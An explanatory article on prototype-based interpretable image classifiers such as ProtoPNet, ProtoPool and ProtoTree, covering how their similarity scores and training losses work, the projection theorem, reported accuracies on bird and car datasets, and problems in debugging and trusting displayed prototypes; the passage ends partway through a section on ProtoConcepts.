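# Prototype-based interpretable neural networks and how their learned prototypes are debugged

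## What a prototype network is and why its prototypes need checking

A prototype network is an image classifier that decides what a picture shows by comparing parts of it with examples learned in training. Each of these examples, called prototypes, normally corresponds to a small patch of a training picture. The network might classify a photograph of a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because one region closely matches a prototype of that sparrow's head and another matches a prototype of its wing. The prototypes also serve as the explanation, so a person can look at them beside the regions they matched and judge whether the reasons are good. If a prototype is bad, such as a patch of sky that counts as evidence for a species of gull, the person can try to remove it. Debugging a prototype network means inspecting and repairing its prototypes in this way.

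An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as the names of 200 birds. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by hand. Training runs the program on thousands of labelled pictures and adjusts the weights slightly until the program gives the right label more often.

Such a program can be split into two parts. The larger part, the backbone, turns the picture into a coarse grid with a list of numbers in each cell. Each list, called a feature vector, encodes what the picture contains around one location, though not in terms that a person could read off. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented a bird classifier called ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, on which most later prototype networks build. Its backbone turned a picture 224 pixels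 wide and high into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. The smaller part uses the grid to compute a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

A list of 128 numbers can also be treated as a point in a 128-dimensional space, called the latent space. Each cell of the grid gives one point, called a latent patch, and each prototype is another point in the same space. The network measures the distance from each prototype to the nearest latent patch of the new picture and converts it into a similarity score, which is high when the two are close. Points that are close in this space may not look alike to a person, because training moves the points to get the labels right and can settle on any notion of similarity that achieves this.

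### Explaining a finished model, or building one that compares

Nobody can tell from an ordinary classifier's weights why it produced a particular output. The common remedy is post-hoc explanation, which applies a separate procedure to the trained classifier to explain its output. The explanation is often a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to the output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that serious decisions should not rest on such explanations. A saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not how the network used them. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

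Rudin's more general point is that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always agreed with the classifier would be the classifier, and the original would be unnecessary. The user doesn't know where the explanation is wrong. An explanation can also match a model's predictions without showing how the model makes them. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so an "explanation" based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model never used race. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) made a related complaint in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, that it may be easy to produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of one decision, none of them correct.

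The alternative is to make the explanation part of the computation. A prototype network calculates its class scores only from the similarity scores, so the comparisons are steps of the decision itself. *This looks like what?*, a survey of the field by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), gives this as one reason why people regard such models as interpretable. It also cites the simple weighted sum in the final step and the claim that prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The weighted sum and the reliance on prototypes follow from the network's design, but training may or may not produce meaningful prototypes.

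In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who work on language rather than images, warned that a claim of inherent interpretability needs checking with the same tests that researchers apply to post-hoc explanations. Their precedent was attention mechanisms, which assign weights to the words of a text and were accepted as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on this.

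### From whole digits to parts of birds

Li and colleagues built a network that compared whole images, with handwritten digits as their main example. An encoder compressed each 784-pixel picture into 40 numbers, and a decoder, trained alongside it, turned 40 numbers back into a picture. The network's fifteen prototypes were points in the same 40-dimensional space, so the decoder could draw them too. Most of the drawings looked like real handwriting. To classify a new digit, the network measured its distance to every prototype and combined the distances using learned weights. When the researchers fed in a 6, the three closest prototypes were the three that looked like a 6.

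To make the drawings of the prototypes look like real images, Li and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. The first pulled every prototype towards at least one training example, and the second pulled every training example towards at least one prototype. When they dropped the first term in a second experiment, with rendered cars, the drawings stopped looking like real images. The network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network of similar complexity. It classified 99.22% of the test pictures correctly on digits, against 99.23% for the ordinary network, and 93.5% on cars, against 94.2%.

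The car experiment also partly shows what information a latent space keeps. The network had to identify which of eleven angles the car was pictured from, and its prototypes all came out in the same average colour. Colour does not help identify the angle, so the prototypes did not preserve it.

Digits and rendered cars are easy to draw. Photographs are not, and Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when someone trains the model on natural images. ProtoPNet has no decoder. Its training includes a step, projection, that replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch of a real training picture of the same class, so that a piece of that picture can go on display instead of a drawing. The prototypes also shrank from whole images to parts, which lets a bird's head match one prototype and its wing another. Nobody has to mark the heads and wings beforehand,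 since training uses only the species label of each picture. (The "prototypical networks" that Snell, Swersky and Zemel described in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) are a different thing, a method for learning new classes from a handful of examples, in which a prototype is the average of a class's feature vectors and need not resemble any real picture.)

### Confounders, and why they should show

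Suppose someone wants a classifier that tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. She photographs the poisonous ones in the woods and the edible ones at home, always on a white plate. The plate is a confounder, a feature that goes with a class in the training data but does not belong to it. A classifier that detects the plate will do very well on these pictures, including any she set aside for testing, but it will label a death cap edible if someone puts it on a plate.

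An ordinary classifier would spread its dependence on the plate across its weights, and the good test score would hide it. A prototype network should make it visible. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) observed in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* that a confounder can influence the output of such a network only if some prototype responds to it. A prototype that responds to the plate should, when displayed, appear as a patch of white china in the list of reasons for "edible". Their example is a blue square on every training picture of one seabird, the crested auklet. Confounders in real data are less tidy, such as text in lung X-rays, or sky, sea and foliage around birds. Someone with some knowledge of mushrooms or lungs can spot them while knowing hardly anything about neural networks, and methods for deleting such prototypes, or for retraining a network to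 avoid them, rely on this.

All this assumes that the displayed patch shows the plate, but it might show the edge of a mushroom cap instead. A grid cell usually depends on an area of the image, its receptive field, that is much larger than the small square it seems to represent. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging, notes that a displayed patch may depend on pixels outside the box around it. The match could therefore depend entirely on the plate around the cap. The person checking the prototypes would see a mushroom, approve the prototype and leave the confounder in place.

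### Three things that can go wrong with a displayed prototype

When a network presents a prototype as a reason for its decision, we can ask whether the prototype drives the decision, whether the picture shows what the network matched, and whether a person reads the picture correctly. Evidence on one of these questions does little to answer the others.

The class score is a sum over prototypes, but a display rarely includes the whole sum, so it can be hard to tell whether a displayed prototype drives the decision. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with an invented network that has five prototypes and two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin. Each similarity score counts towards a class in proportion to a weight.

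| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in picture A | Score in picture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Total for royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

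The royal's beak has the highest score, 8, in both pictures. A display limited to the single best match would therefore give the same reason twice, although the network classifies picture A as a royal penguin and picture B as an emperor. In B, the displayed prototype even counts towards royal rather than emperor. Showing more prototypes makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because ProtoPNet's designers fixed the number in advance, regardless of how many a given case needs. The built-in guarantee covers the full list of scores and weights, which a user may never see.

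Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, accept that a prototype network's reasoning is correct by design, except for the visualisation, the step from a vector to an image patch. The network compares vectors, and a separate procedure produces the patches that people look at. In ProtoPNet, this procedure enlarges the coarse grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and cuts out the region where they are highest. Whether the contents of that region produced the score has to be tested, for example by removing pixels and checking whether the score changes.

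Even if a prototype's picture shows a red head and the match really was to that head, a person can still be wrong about whether the network matched its colour, shape or texture. Elhadri and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since the comparison yields a number but no account of what the number measures. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) makes the more general point that two images can have similar latent representations without sharing any features that a person would recognise as similar.

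Faithfulness, a term used throughout this literature, covers only the first two questions. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the prototypes shown drove the decision and their pictures show what the network matched. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, because people act on it. They also hold that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A survey in which users like the prototypes is thus no evidence that the prototypes are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, and want researchers to measure how faithful a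 method is and for which inputs.

Few researchers measure whether explanations are faithful. Of the 101 medical imaging papers that Le and colleagues analysed in detail, 26 offered explanations in terms of parts or cases, and four of those tested faithfulness. This matters for debugging because if a picture shows sky when the match came from the edge of a wing, a careful person will delete a useful prototype.

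### Why so much of the evidence is about birds

Most of these methods have been tested on the same collection of bird photographs, CUB-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues assembled it in 2011 and describe it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They searched Flickr for 200 species and had several paid online workers check each picture, which left 11,788 photographs, about 60 for most species. Workers then drew a box around each bird, marked 15 body parts and answered questions that yield 312 yes-or-no attributes, mostly about the colour, pattern or shape of a part. Each part's position is the median of five workers' clicks.

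Birds suit prototype networks because all species share the same basic parts, yet some species, such as many sparrows, are nearly impossible for even expert birdwatchers to tell apart. Identifying a species often depends on a detail of one part, which a part-sized prototype can capture. The task was hard for machines in 2011, when Wah and colleagues' baseline identified the right species in 10.3% of full photographs, and in 17.3% when they supplied the true positions of the parts.

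The annotations matter more for checking than for training. ProtoPNet learns without the part positions, so researchers can use them afterwards as an independent record of where the beak or wing is and compare a prototype's activation with it. The bounding boxes allow a cruder test of whether the activation falls on the bird or the background. Because Chen and colleagues used CUB for ProtoPNet, anyone with a new design has a reason to use it too, and *Diverse by Design* (Lin, 2026) still does.

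Caltech warns on the CUB web page that some of the dataset's photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large general collection on which researchers commonly train a backbone before training it on birds. A network may therefore have already been trained on some of its test pictures, which could somewhat inflate accuracy figures on CUB. The explanations have a different limitation. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that almost anyone can see when a match between birds is absurd. A person may have no such instinct for medical scans, so a misleading prototype can pass unnoticed.

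## How a prototype layer turns an image into a class score

After ProtoPNet's backbone turns an image into a grid of latent patches, the remaining calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The prototype layer computes the similarity scores, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them for each class.

### From distances to similarity scores

Chen and colleagues built their backbones from six standard image classifiers in the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. They removed the final layers of each classifier and kept the weights it had learned from ImageNet. They then added two small layers that recombine the numbers within each grid cell without mixing cells. The second layer also squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1.

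A 7 by 7 grid has 49 latent patches. For the birds, the network has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of numbers as long as a latent patch. To compare a patch with a prototype, the network subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. The result is the squared distance, d. It is 0 if the lists are identical, and for lists of 128 numbers it could in principle reach 128. The network then computes

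similarity = ln((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ln is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when d is 0. If ε is 0.0001, the scores run as follows.

| Squared distance d | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 9.21 | 6.81 | 4.61 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The score always falls as the distance grows, but most of the fall is close to the prototype. Increasing the distance from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the score by 2.2 points, while increasing it from 1 to 10 lowers it by only 0.6. A near-perfect match therefore counts for far more than a mediocre one, and a patch far from the prototype adds almost nothing.

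Each prototype now has 49 scores, one for each cell of the grid, which together make up its activation map. The network keeps only the highest as the prototype's score for the whole picture. This means a head prototype can score just as well on a bird in the top left corner as on one in the middle. It also means that a second good match elsewhere in the picture adds nothing, and that the prototype layer does not account for whether the cell that matched a head is near the cell that matched a wing.

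### A worked example with two sparrows

Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. A prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head scores 3.954 on it, while a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.447. With ε again at 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.31. The photograph's best patch is about sixteen times closer to the first prototype in squared distance, or four times closer in ordinary distance.

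For most of training, the last layer has fixed weights. A prototype counts with weight 1 towards its own class and with weight −0.5 towards every other class. If the network had only these two prototypes and two classes, the class scores would be

clay-colored sparrow: 1 × 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23

Brewer's sparrow: 1 × 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

The network turns class scores into probabilities with a standard step called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Here, the clay-colored sparrow gets a probability of about 0.98. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores.

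A trained network does the same sum with more prototypes and with learned weights. *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows part of such a sum for a European goldfinch that ProtoPNet classified. The best prototype has a similarity score of 4.439 and a weight of 1.185, so it contributes 5.260 points. The next two contribute 5.089 and 4.575. The goldfinch class total is 33.216 points, so these three prototypes, which all show a wing, account for 45% of it.

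When the network is wrong, the same arithmetic shows which comparisons to examine. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the network labels a Wilson's warbler as a prothonotary warbler, by 18.698 points to 15.979. The list of contributions shows that the wing matched two prothonotary prototypes, and that the head matched a prothonotary head better than it matched two of the Wilson's warbler prototypes that responded to the same region.

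### Shaping the latent space

At first, the prototypes and distances are meaningless, because the prototypes are arbitrary points and the backbone was trained to classify the general mix of objects in ImageNet rather than to tell sparrows apart. Training has to arrange the latent space so that closeness to a clay-colored sparrow prototype is good evidence of a clay-colored sparrow. It does this in three stages: gradient descent on the backbone and the prototypes, then projection, then a separate fit of the last layer.

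Gradient descent changes the backbone's weights and the prototypes in whichever direction lowers a single quantity, the loss. ProtoPNet's loss has three parts:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

Cross-entropy measures classification errors. For each picture it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so it is 0.023 for the sparrow in the example above and would be large if the network had confidently chosen the wrong species. The cluster cost (Clst) and the separation cost (Sep) act on the distances directly. For n training pictures, they are

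Clst = (1/n) Σ min ‖z − p‖², with the minimum taken over all latent patches z of a picture and all prototypes p of the picture's own class

Sep = −(1/n) Σ min ‖z − p‖², with the minimum taken over all latent patches z of a picture and all prototypes p of the other classes

The sums run over the training pictures, and ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance d. In the two-sparrow example, the photograph would contribute 0.019 to the cluster cost and −0.31 to the separation cost. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two costs. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues set them to 1 and 0.1 for pictures of the standard size.

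The cluster cost penalizes the network when no part of an image is close to a prototype of the image's own class. Without it, the network could still classify well if images were far from every prototype but closer to those of the right class, and the claim that "this looks like that" would be unfounded. The separation cost discourages prototypes from representing features that other classes share. If a prototype of the clay-colored sparrow represented brown feathers in general, patches from many other sparrows would lie close to it, and the separation cost would rise.

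The fixed weight of −0.5 pushes training in the same direction. When a picture of one species matches a prototype of another, the match lowers the correct class's score and raises the cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the last layer fixed during this stage. If its weights could change, training could compensate for a badly placed prototype by changing its weight instead of moving it.

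Both costs contain a minimum, so they constrain only the closest match between a patch and a prototype. The cluster cost is satisfied as soon as one patch of a picture is close to one of the ten prototypes of its class. The other nine don't have to match anything or differ from one another, so repeats like the three wings in the goldfinch example can be expected. Neither cost requires a prototype to show the bird. Chen and colleagues found prototypes of green background, with patches of foliage from photographs of different species clustered around them. They note that foliage is some evidence against a seabird, but that it can also mislead the network because many species live in the woods. The separation cost discourages such prototypes but doesn't rule them out.

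CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, so Chen and colleagues rotated, skewed, sheared and mirrored them to make about 1,200 per species. For the first five passes through this enlarged set, they trained only the prototypes and the two new layers, and kept the rest of the backbone fixed. They then trained everything except the last layer together.

### Projection onto real patches

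After gradient descent, projection moves each prototype onto a real latent patch, so that there is a piece of a photograph to display:

new p = the latent patch z, from any training picture of the same class, for which ‖z − p‖ is smallest

Each species has about 30 original photographs with 49 patches each, which gives roughly 1,470 candidate patches before counting the altered copies. After projection, the prototype is exactly equal to one latent patch, at a known place in the grid of a known photograph. The distance between the prototype and that patch is 0, so the photograph scores 9.21, the maximum when ε is 0.0001.

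The search stays within the class because the prototype has to represent that class. If a clay-colored sparrow prototype were matched to a patch from an image of a Brewer's sparrow, the network would present a picture of one species as evidence for another.

Two prototypes can land on the same patch, as happened with a pair of common tern prototypes that each had a weight of 1.323. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a problem, because one can treat the pair as a single prototype with a weight of 2.646. They add that a network generally has fewer distinct prototypes than its designers allotted. But to a reader, an explanation that shows the same picture twice seems to contain more separate reasons than it does. Deleting one of the pair also leaves half of its influence in place.

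The prototype exactly matches the patch only while the backbone stays the same. Further training of the backbone changes the photograph's latent patches, so the stored prototype no longer equals any of them until the next projection.

### What the projection theorem guarantees

Moving a prototype changes its score on every picture, so projection could damage a network that was working well. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem that limits the damage. It applies to a picture that the network labels correctly before projection. Let r be the ordinary distance, not squared, from a prototype to the picture's nearest latent patch before projection, and let δ be some number between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes the following:

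- The latent patch of the picture that was nearest to each prototype is still the nearest after projection.
- Projection moves a prototype of the correct class by at most (√(1 + δ) − 1) × r, and r² is at most 1 − δ.
- Projection moves a prototype of any other class by at most θ × r − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ).
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m.
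- Each prototype has weight 1 for its own class and weight 0 for all others.

Under these assumptions, the score of the correct class falls by at most

Δ = m × ln((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. If the correct class was ahead of the runner-up by at least 2Δ, the picture keeps its label.

With ten prototypes per class, Δ is 8.1 when δ is 0.5 and approaches 6.9 as δ nears 0 or 1. The correct class therefore needs a lead of at least 13.9 points, or odds of about a million to one over the runner-up. Few pictures of similar species are likely to reach that. In an example from the first version of the paper, a correctly labelled Lincoln's sparrow scores 22.749 points against 14.891 for Henslow's sparrow. That lead of 7.9 points gives odds of about 2,600 to one, but it is little more than half of what the theorem requires. The comparison is only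 a rough guide, because the scores come from a finished network, after projection and with learned weights.

The formula for Δ is looser than it needs to be. When δ is close to 0, the prototypes hardly move and the scores can hardly change, yet Δ for ten prototypes stays near 6.9. This is due to the factor 2 − δ, which comes from bounding the top and bottom of the similarity formula separately. When a patch ends up further from a prototype, d + 1 grows along with d + ε, which reduces the fall in the score. One prototype's score can therefore fall by at most ln(1 + δ). For ten prototypes and a δ of 0.1, that limits the loss to 0.95 points, and a similar calculation limits the gain of any other class to about 1.0. A lead of 2 points would therefore be enough, while the published formula requires 14.7.

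The network enters its first projection with weights of −0.5 for the other classes, not the assumed 0, but the predicted label is the same either way. With the −0.5 weights, the score of a class equals 1.5 times the sum of its own prototypes' scores, minus half the sum of all prototypes' scores. The subtracted part is the same for every class, so the ranking is the same as with weights of 1 and 0.

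The assumption about how far prototypes may move is a more serious problem. Projection picks the nearest training patch of the class, so r is at least as large as the move for every training picture of that class. At a δ of 0.1, the move may be at most 5% of r, so the patches of the other training pictures of the class would have to lie at least twenty times as far from the old prototype as the patch that projection picked. But the cluster cost draws the patches of a class together around its prototypes, and in a tight cluster many of them could easily be at similar distances. The training picture that supplies the new prototype breaks the assumption unless the move is zero, because its r equals the move, but its score only goes up.

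The theorem gives a reason to expect projection to do little harm when the prototypes are already very close to real patches, but it does not certify any particular network. Anyone who has trained a network can measure its accuracy before and after projection, which takes two passes over a set of labelled images and requires no assumptions about distances.

### Fitting the last layer

After projection, Chen and colleagues freeze the backbone and the prototypes and train only the last layer. For 200 species and 2,000 prototypes it has 400,000 weights. Of these, 2,000 connect a prototype to its own class and 398,000 connect one to a different class. The loss is now

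loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ |w|, with the sum taken over the weights that connect a prototype to a class other than its own

where λ is 0.0001. The penalty pulls those 398,000 weights from −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning by elimination, in which a bird belongs to one species because it doesn't look like another. With the cross-class weights near 0, almost all of a class's points come from its own ten prototypes, and a person can read the list as evidence in favour.

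Because everything else is fixed, the similarity scores of the training images are constants and the problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. The fit also raises accuracy after projection without changing the prototypes or the latent space.

The penalty doesn't apply to the weights that connect a prototype to its own class, so those weights can take any value. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, found that some of them become negative. A strong match with such a prototype then lowers the score of its own class. An explanation that shows the matching pictures without their weights would present evidence against the class as evidence for it. Huang and colleagues avoid this with a last layer that allows only positive weights and connects each prototype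 only to its own class.

### Making the heat map

To make a heat map, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the photograph, interpolating between its 49 values, and overlay it in colour. The smooth contours around a bird's head come from this interpolation, because the original map has only one value for each square of 32 by 32 pixels.

The patch displayed for a photograph is the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel whose score in the enlarged activation map is in the top 5% for that photograph. The prototype's own picture is cropped the same way, around the peak of the activation map that the network produces for the training photograph the prototype came from.

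The 5% threshold is relative to each map, so in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph it always selects about 2,500 pixels, roughly the area of two and a half grid cells, whether the best score is 9 or 0.9. The size of the rectangle therefore doesn't show how good the match was. Readers need the similarity score printed beside it for that. If the top pixels lie in two separate places, the rectangle covers both and everything in between.

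Each heat map shows where the photograph resembles a single prototype, which may not be where most of the evidence for the class lies. The method also assumes that a cell in the top right of the grid describes the top right of the photograph. Later researchers tested this assumption, which a separate section discusses.

Larger images give a finer grid. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also trained a network on cropped images of 336 × 336 pixels, expecting smoother heat maps and patches that cover a smaller share of the image. This network classified 74.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 74.5% for the 224-pixel network.

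### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues (2019) cropped the CUB photographs to the birds' bounding boxes, then trained each backbone twice, once as an ordinary classifier and once inside ProtoPNet. Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison and added Stanford Cars, a set of 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each network classified correctly.

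| Backbone | CUB, 2019: ordinary | CUB, 2019: ProtoPNet | CUB, repeat: ordinary | CUB, repeat: ProtoPNet | Cars, repeat: ordinary | Cars, repeat: ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 77.2 | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 92.8 | 88.5 |
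| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 92.0 | 87.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 92.5 | 89.5 |

In the 2019 results on CUB, ProtoPNet is more accurate than the ordinary classifier with the two VGG backbones and less accurate, by up to 3.5 points, with the other four. Other groups reported similar figures. Wang and colleagues came within 1.3 points of every 2019 result, and Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained ProtoPNet independently, got 79.58% with ResNet-34 and 76.39% with VGG-19.

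A better backbone helps ordinary classifiers more than it helps ProtoPNet. In the 2019 results, accuracy ranges from 74.6% to 82.3% for the ordinary classifiers and from 76.1% to 80.2% for ProtoPNet. Using prototypes therefore lowers accuracy most where the ordinary classifier is strongest. Wang and colleagues, whose own prototype network also lost some accuracy on cars, attribute the loss to skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers in ResNet and DenseNet. They suggest that these connections make it harder to learn features of separate parts, but they did not test the idea.

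For cars, Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet came within 3 points of the ordinary classifiers, while Wang and colleagues found gaps of up to 4.3 points. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how well each group trained the ordinary classifier. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) lists the original DenseNet-121 accuracies as 89.7% for the ordinary classifier and 86.8% for ProtoPNet. In the repeat experiment, ProtoPNet improved by 0.9 points and the ordinary classifier by 2.3.

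In other tests, ProtoPNet falls further behind the ordinary classifier. On Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of dog breeds, *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) reports that ProtoPNet trailed by 3.7 points with VGG-19, 6.8 with DenseNet-161 and 9.0 with ResNet-152. Huang and colleagues tried ProtoPNet on CUB with three vision transformers, a newer type of backbone, and found gaps of 4.0, 4.1 and 6.5 points. Chen and colleagues' phrase "comparable accuracy" is fair for birds with the backbones of 2019 but too generous for dogs.

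The first version of the ProtoPNet paper also tested the network on mammograms cropped to a benign or malignant tumour. ProtoPNet classified 82.6% of them correctly, against 84.0% for an ordinary VGG-16. The 1.4-point difference means little, because the test set had only 328 images and another researcher had trained the VGG-16 and reported its result.

Chen and colleagues recovered some accuracy by adding together the class scores of several networks. The result is still a sum of weighted similarity scores, so every contribution can be listed. Three ProtoPNets with different backbones reached 84.8% on cropped birds and 91.4% on cars, close to the 85.1% and 91.3% of B-CNN, an ordinary classifier. Later designs did better. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 93.8% on cars for three combined networks. Combining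 networks also adds prototypes to check, and three ProtoPNets trained on the birds have 6,000 in total.

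## Choosing a prototype design

ProtoPNet gives each bird species ten prototypes of its own, so checking the whole network means looking at 2,000 pictures. Most later designs reduce that number or try to make each prototype easier to understand. The design also determines what a person can repair later and how many classes a repair affects.

### Prototypes for one class or for many

Many sparrows have similar streaked brown backs, and ProtoPNet has to store the pattern separately for each species. ProtoPShare, a design from 2021, removes such duplicates after training. Zielinski (2023), one of its designers, describes the procedure as training an ordinary ProtoPNet, then repeatedly merging the two most similar prototypes. Two prototypes count as similar if they activate alike on the training images, so they can merge even if they lie far apart in the latent space. Merging lowers accuracy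 somewhat. When Lin tested both designs on CUB with the same backbone, ProtoPShare classified 74.4% of the images correctly and ProtoPNet 76.1%.

*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProtoPool, a network whose classes share prototypes from the start. Each class has a fixed number of slots, which it fills from a common pool of prototypes. Gradient descent cannot adjust an all-or-nothing choice, so each slot begins with a probability for every prototype in the pool. Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to these probabilities and sharpens them until one prototype has nearly all the weight. A constraint keeps a class from using the same prototype in two slots.

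ProtoPool shares prototypes between species, so it needs just 202 for the 200 bird species in CUB. *This Looks Like Those* reports that ProtoPool with a DenseNet-161 backbone reached 80.3% accuracy on CUB, compared with 80.1% for a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes. ProtoPool's explanations are harder to follow because the picture beside a match may show another species. In one example, it matches the head of a brown thrasher to the blue head of a barn swallow. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) cites a user study in which sharing made ProtoPool significantly less interpretable than ProtoPNet.

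If a single prototype of open sea counts as evidence for a dozen seabirds, a person only has to find and delete it once. But deleting a shared prototype also removes it from any class where it was useful. It is safer to set its weight to zero for only the affected class.

### A sum or a decision tree

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point, or node, holds one prototype. An image goes right if it contains the prototype and left if it does not. In their example, an image with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye is classified as a scarlet tanager.

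During training, every image goes both ways at once, in proportions that gradient descent can adjust. If r is the ordinary distance from the prototype to the nearest latent patch, then

share going right = e^(−r)

share going left = 1 − e^(−r)

An exact match sends the whole image right, and a distance of 1 sends 37% of it right. The share that reaches a leaf, an end point of the tree, is the product of the shares along the path. Suppose the share going right is 0.9 at the red chest, 0.8 at the black wing and 0.1 at the eye stripe. The path to the scarlet tanager's leaf goes right at the first two and left at the third, so 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 65%, of the image reaches it. Each leaf holds a learned probability for every class, and the network averages these probabilities, weighted by the share that reaches each leaf.

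A tree with nine levels of nodes has 511 prototypes and 512 leaves. After training, Nauta and colleagues delete the leaves whose highest class probability is barely above chance (0.5% for 200 species), along with any nodes this makes unnecessary. About 200 prototypes remain for CUB. They also found that the trained tree can send each image down only one branch at every node without losing accuracy. A test image then passes through about eight nodes on average, few enough for a person to check them all.

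With the same backbone and 202 prototypes each, ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy on CUB and ProtoPool reached 85.5%. On some other datasets, ProtoTree does much worse than ProtoPNet. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.9% for ProtoTree and 77.4% for ProtoPNet on dog breeds, and 17.5% and 92.1% on flowers.

A tree also reasons by elimination, which Chen and colleagues had tried to avoid. Nauta and colleagues consider this close to how people reason and a way to use fewer prototypes, while Rymarczyk and colleagues list it among the shortcomings of earlier designs. Reasoning by elimination makes debugging harder because, when a decision depends on the absence of a stripe, there is no matching region for a person to inspect.

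A wrong answer is easy to trace in a tree, because one of about eight nodes must have sent the image the wrong way, but repairing that node is harder. Suppose a node near the top responds to sky. Removing it means discarding one of its two branches, along with every prototype and leaf on that branch. Giving the node a new prototype keeps both branches but reroutes images of many species to leaves that learned their class probabilities under the old routing.

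### One picture per prototype or several

A single patch often leaves open what a prototype responds to. ProtoConcepts, the design that *This Looks Like Those* introduced, makes each prototype a ball in the latent space instead of a point, and displays the training patches that lie inside it. If d is the squared distance from a patch to the centre of the ball, the score is

similarity = the smaller of ln((d + 1) / (d + ε)) and ln((r + 1) / (r + ε))

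so every patch with d of at most r gets the same score. If r is 0.1, for example, no patch can score more than 2.40, whereas an exact match in ProtoPNet scores 9.21. A near-perfect match therefore no longer outweighs several good ones.

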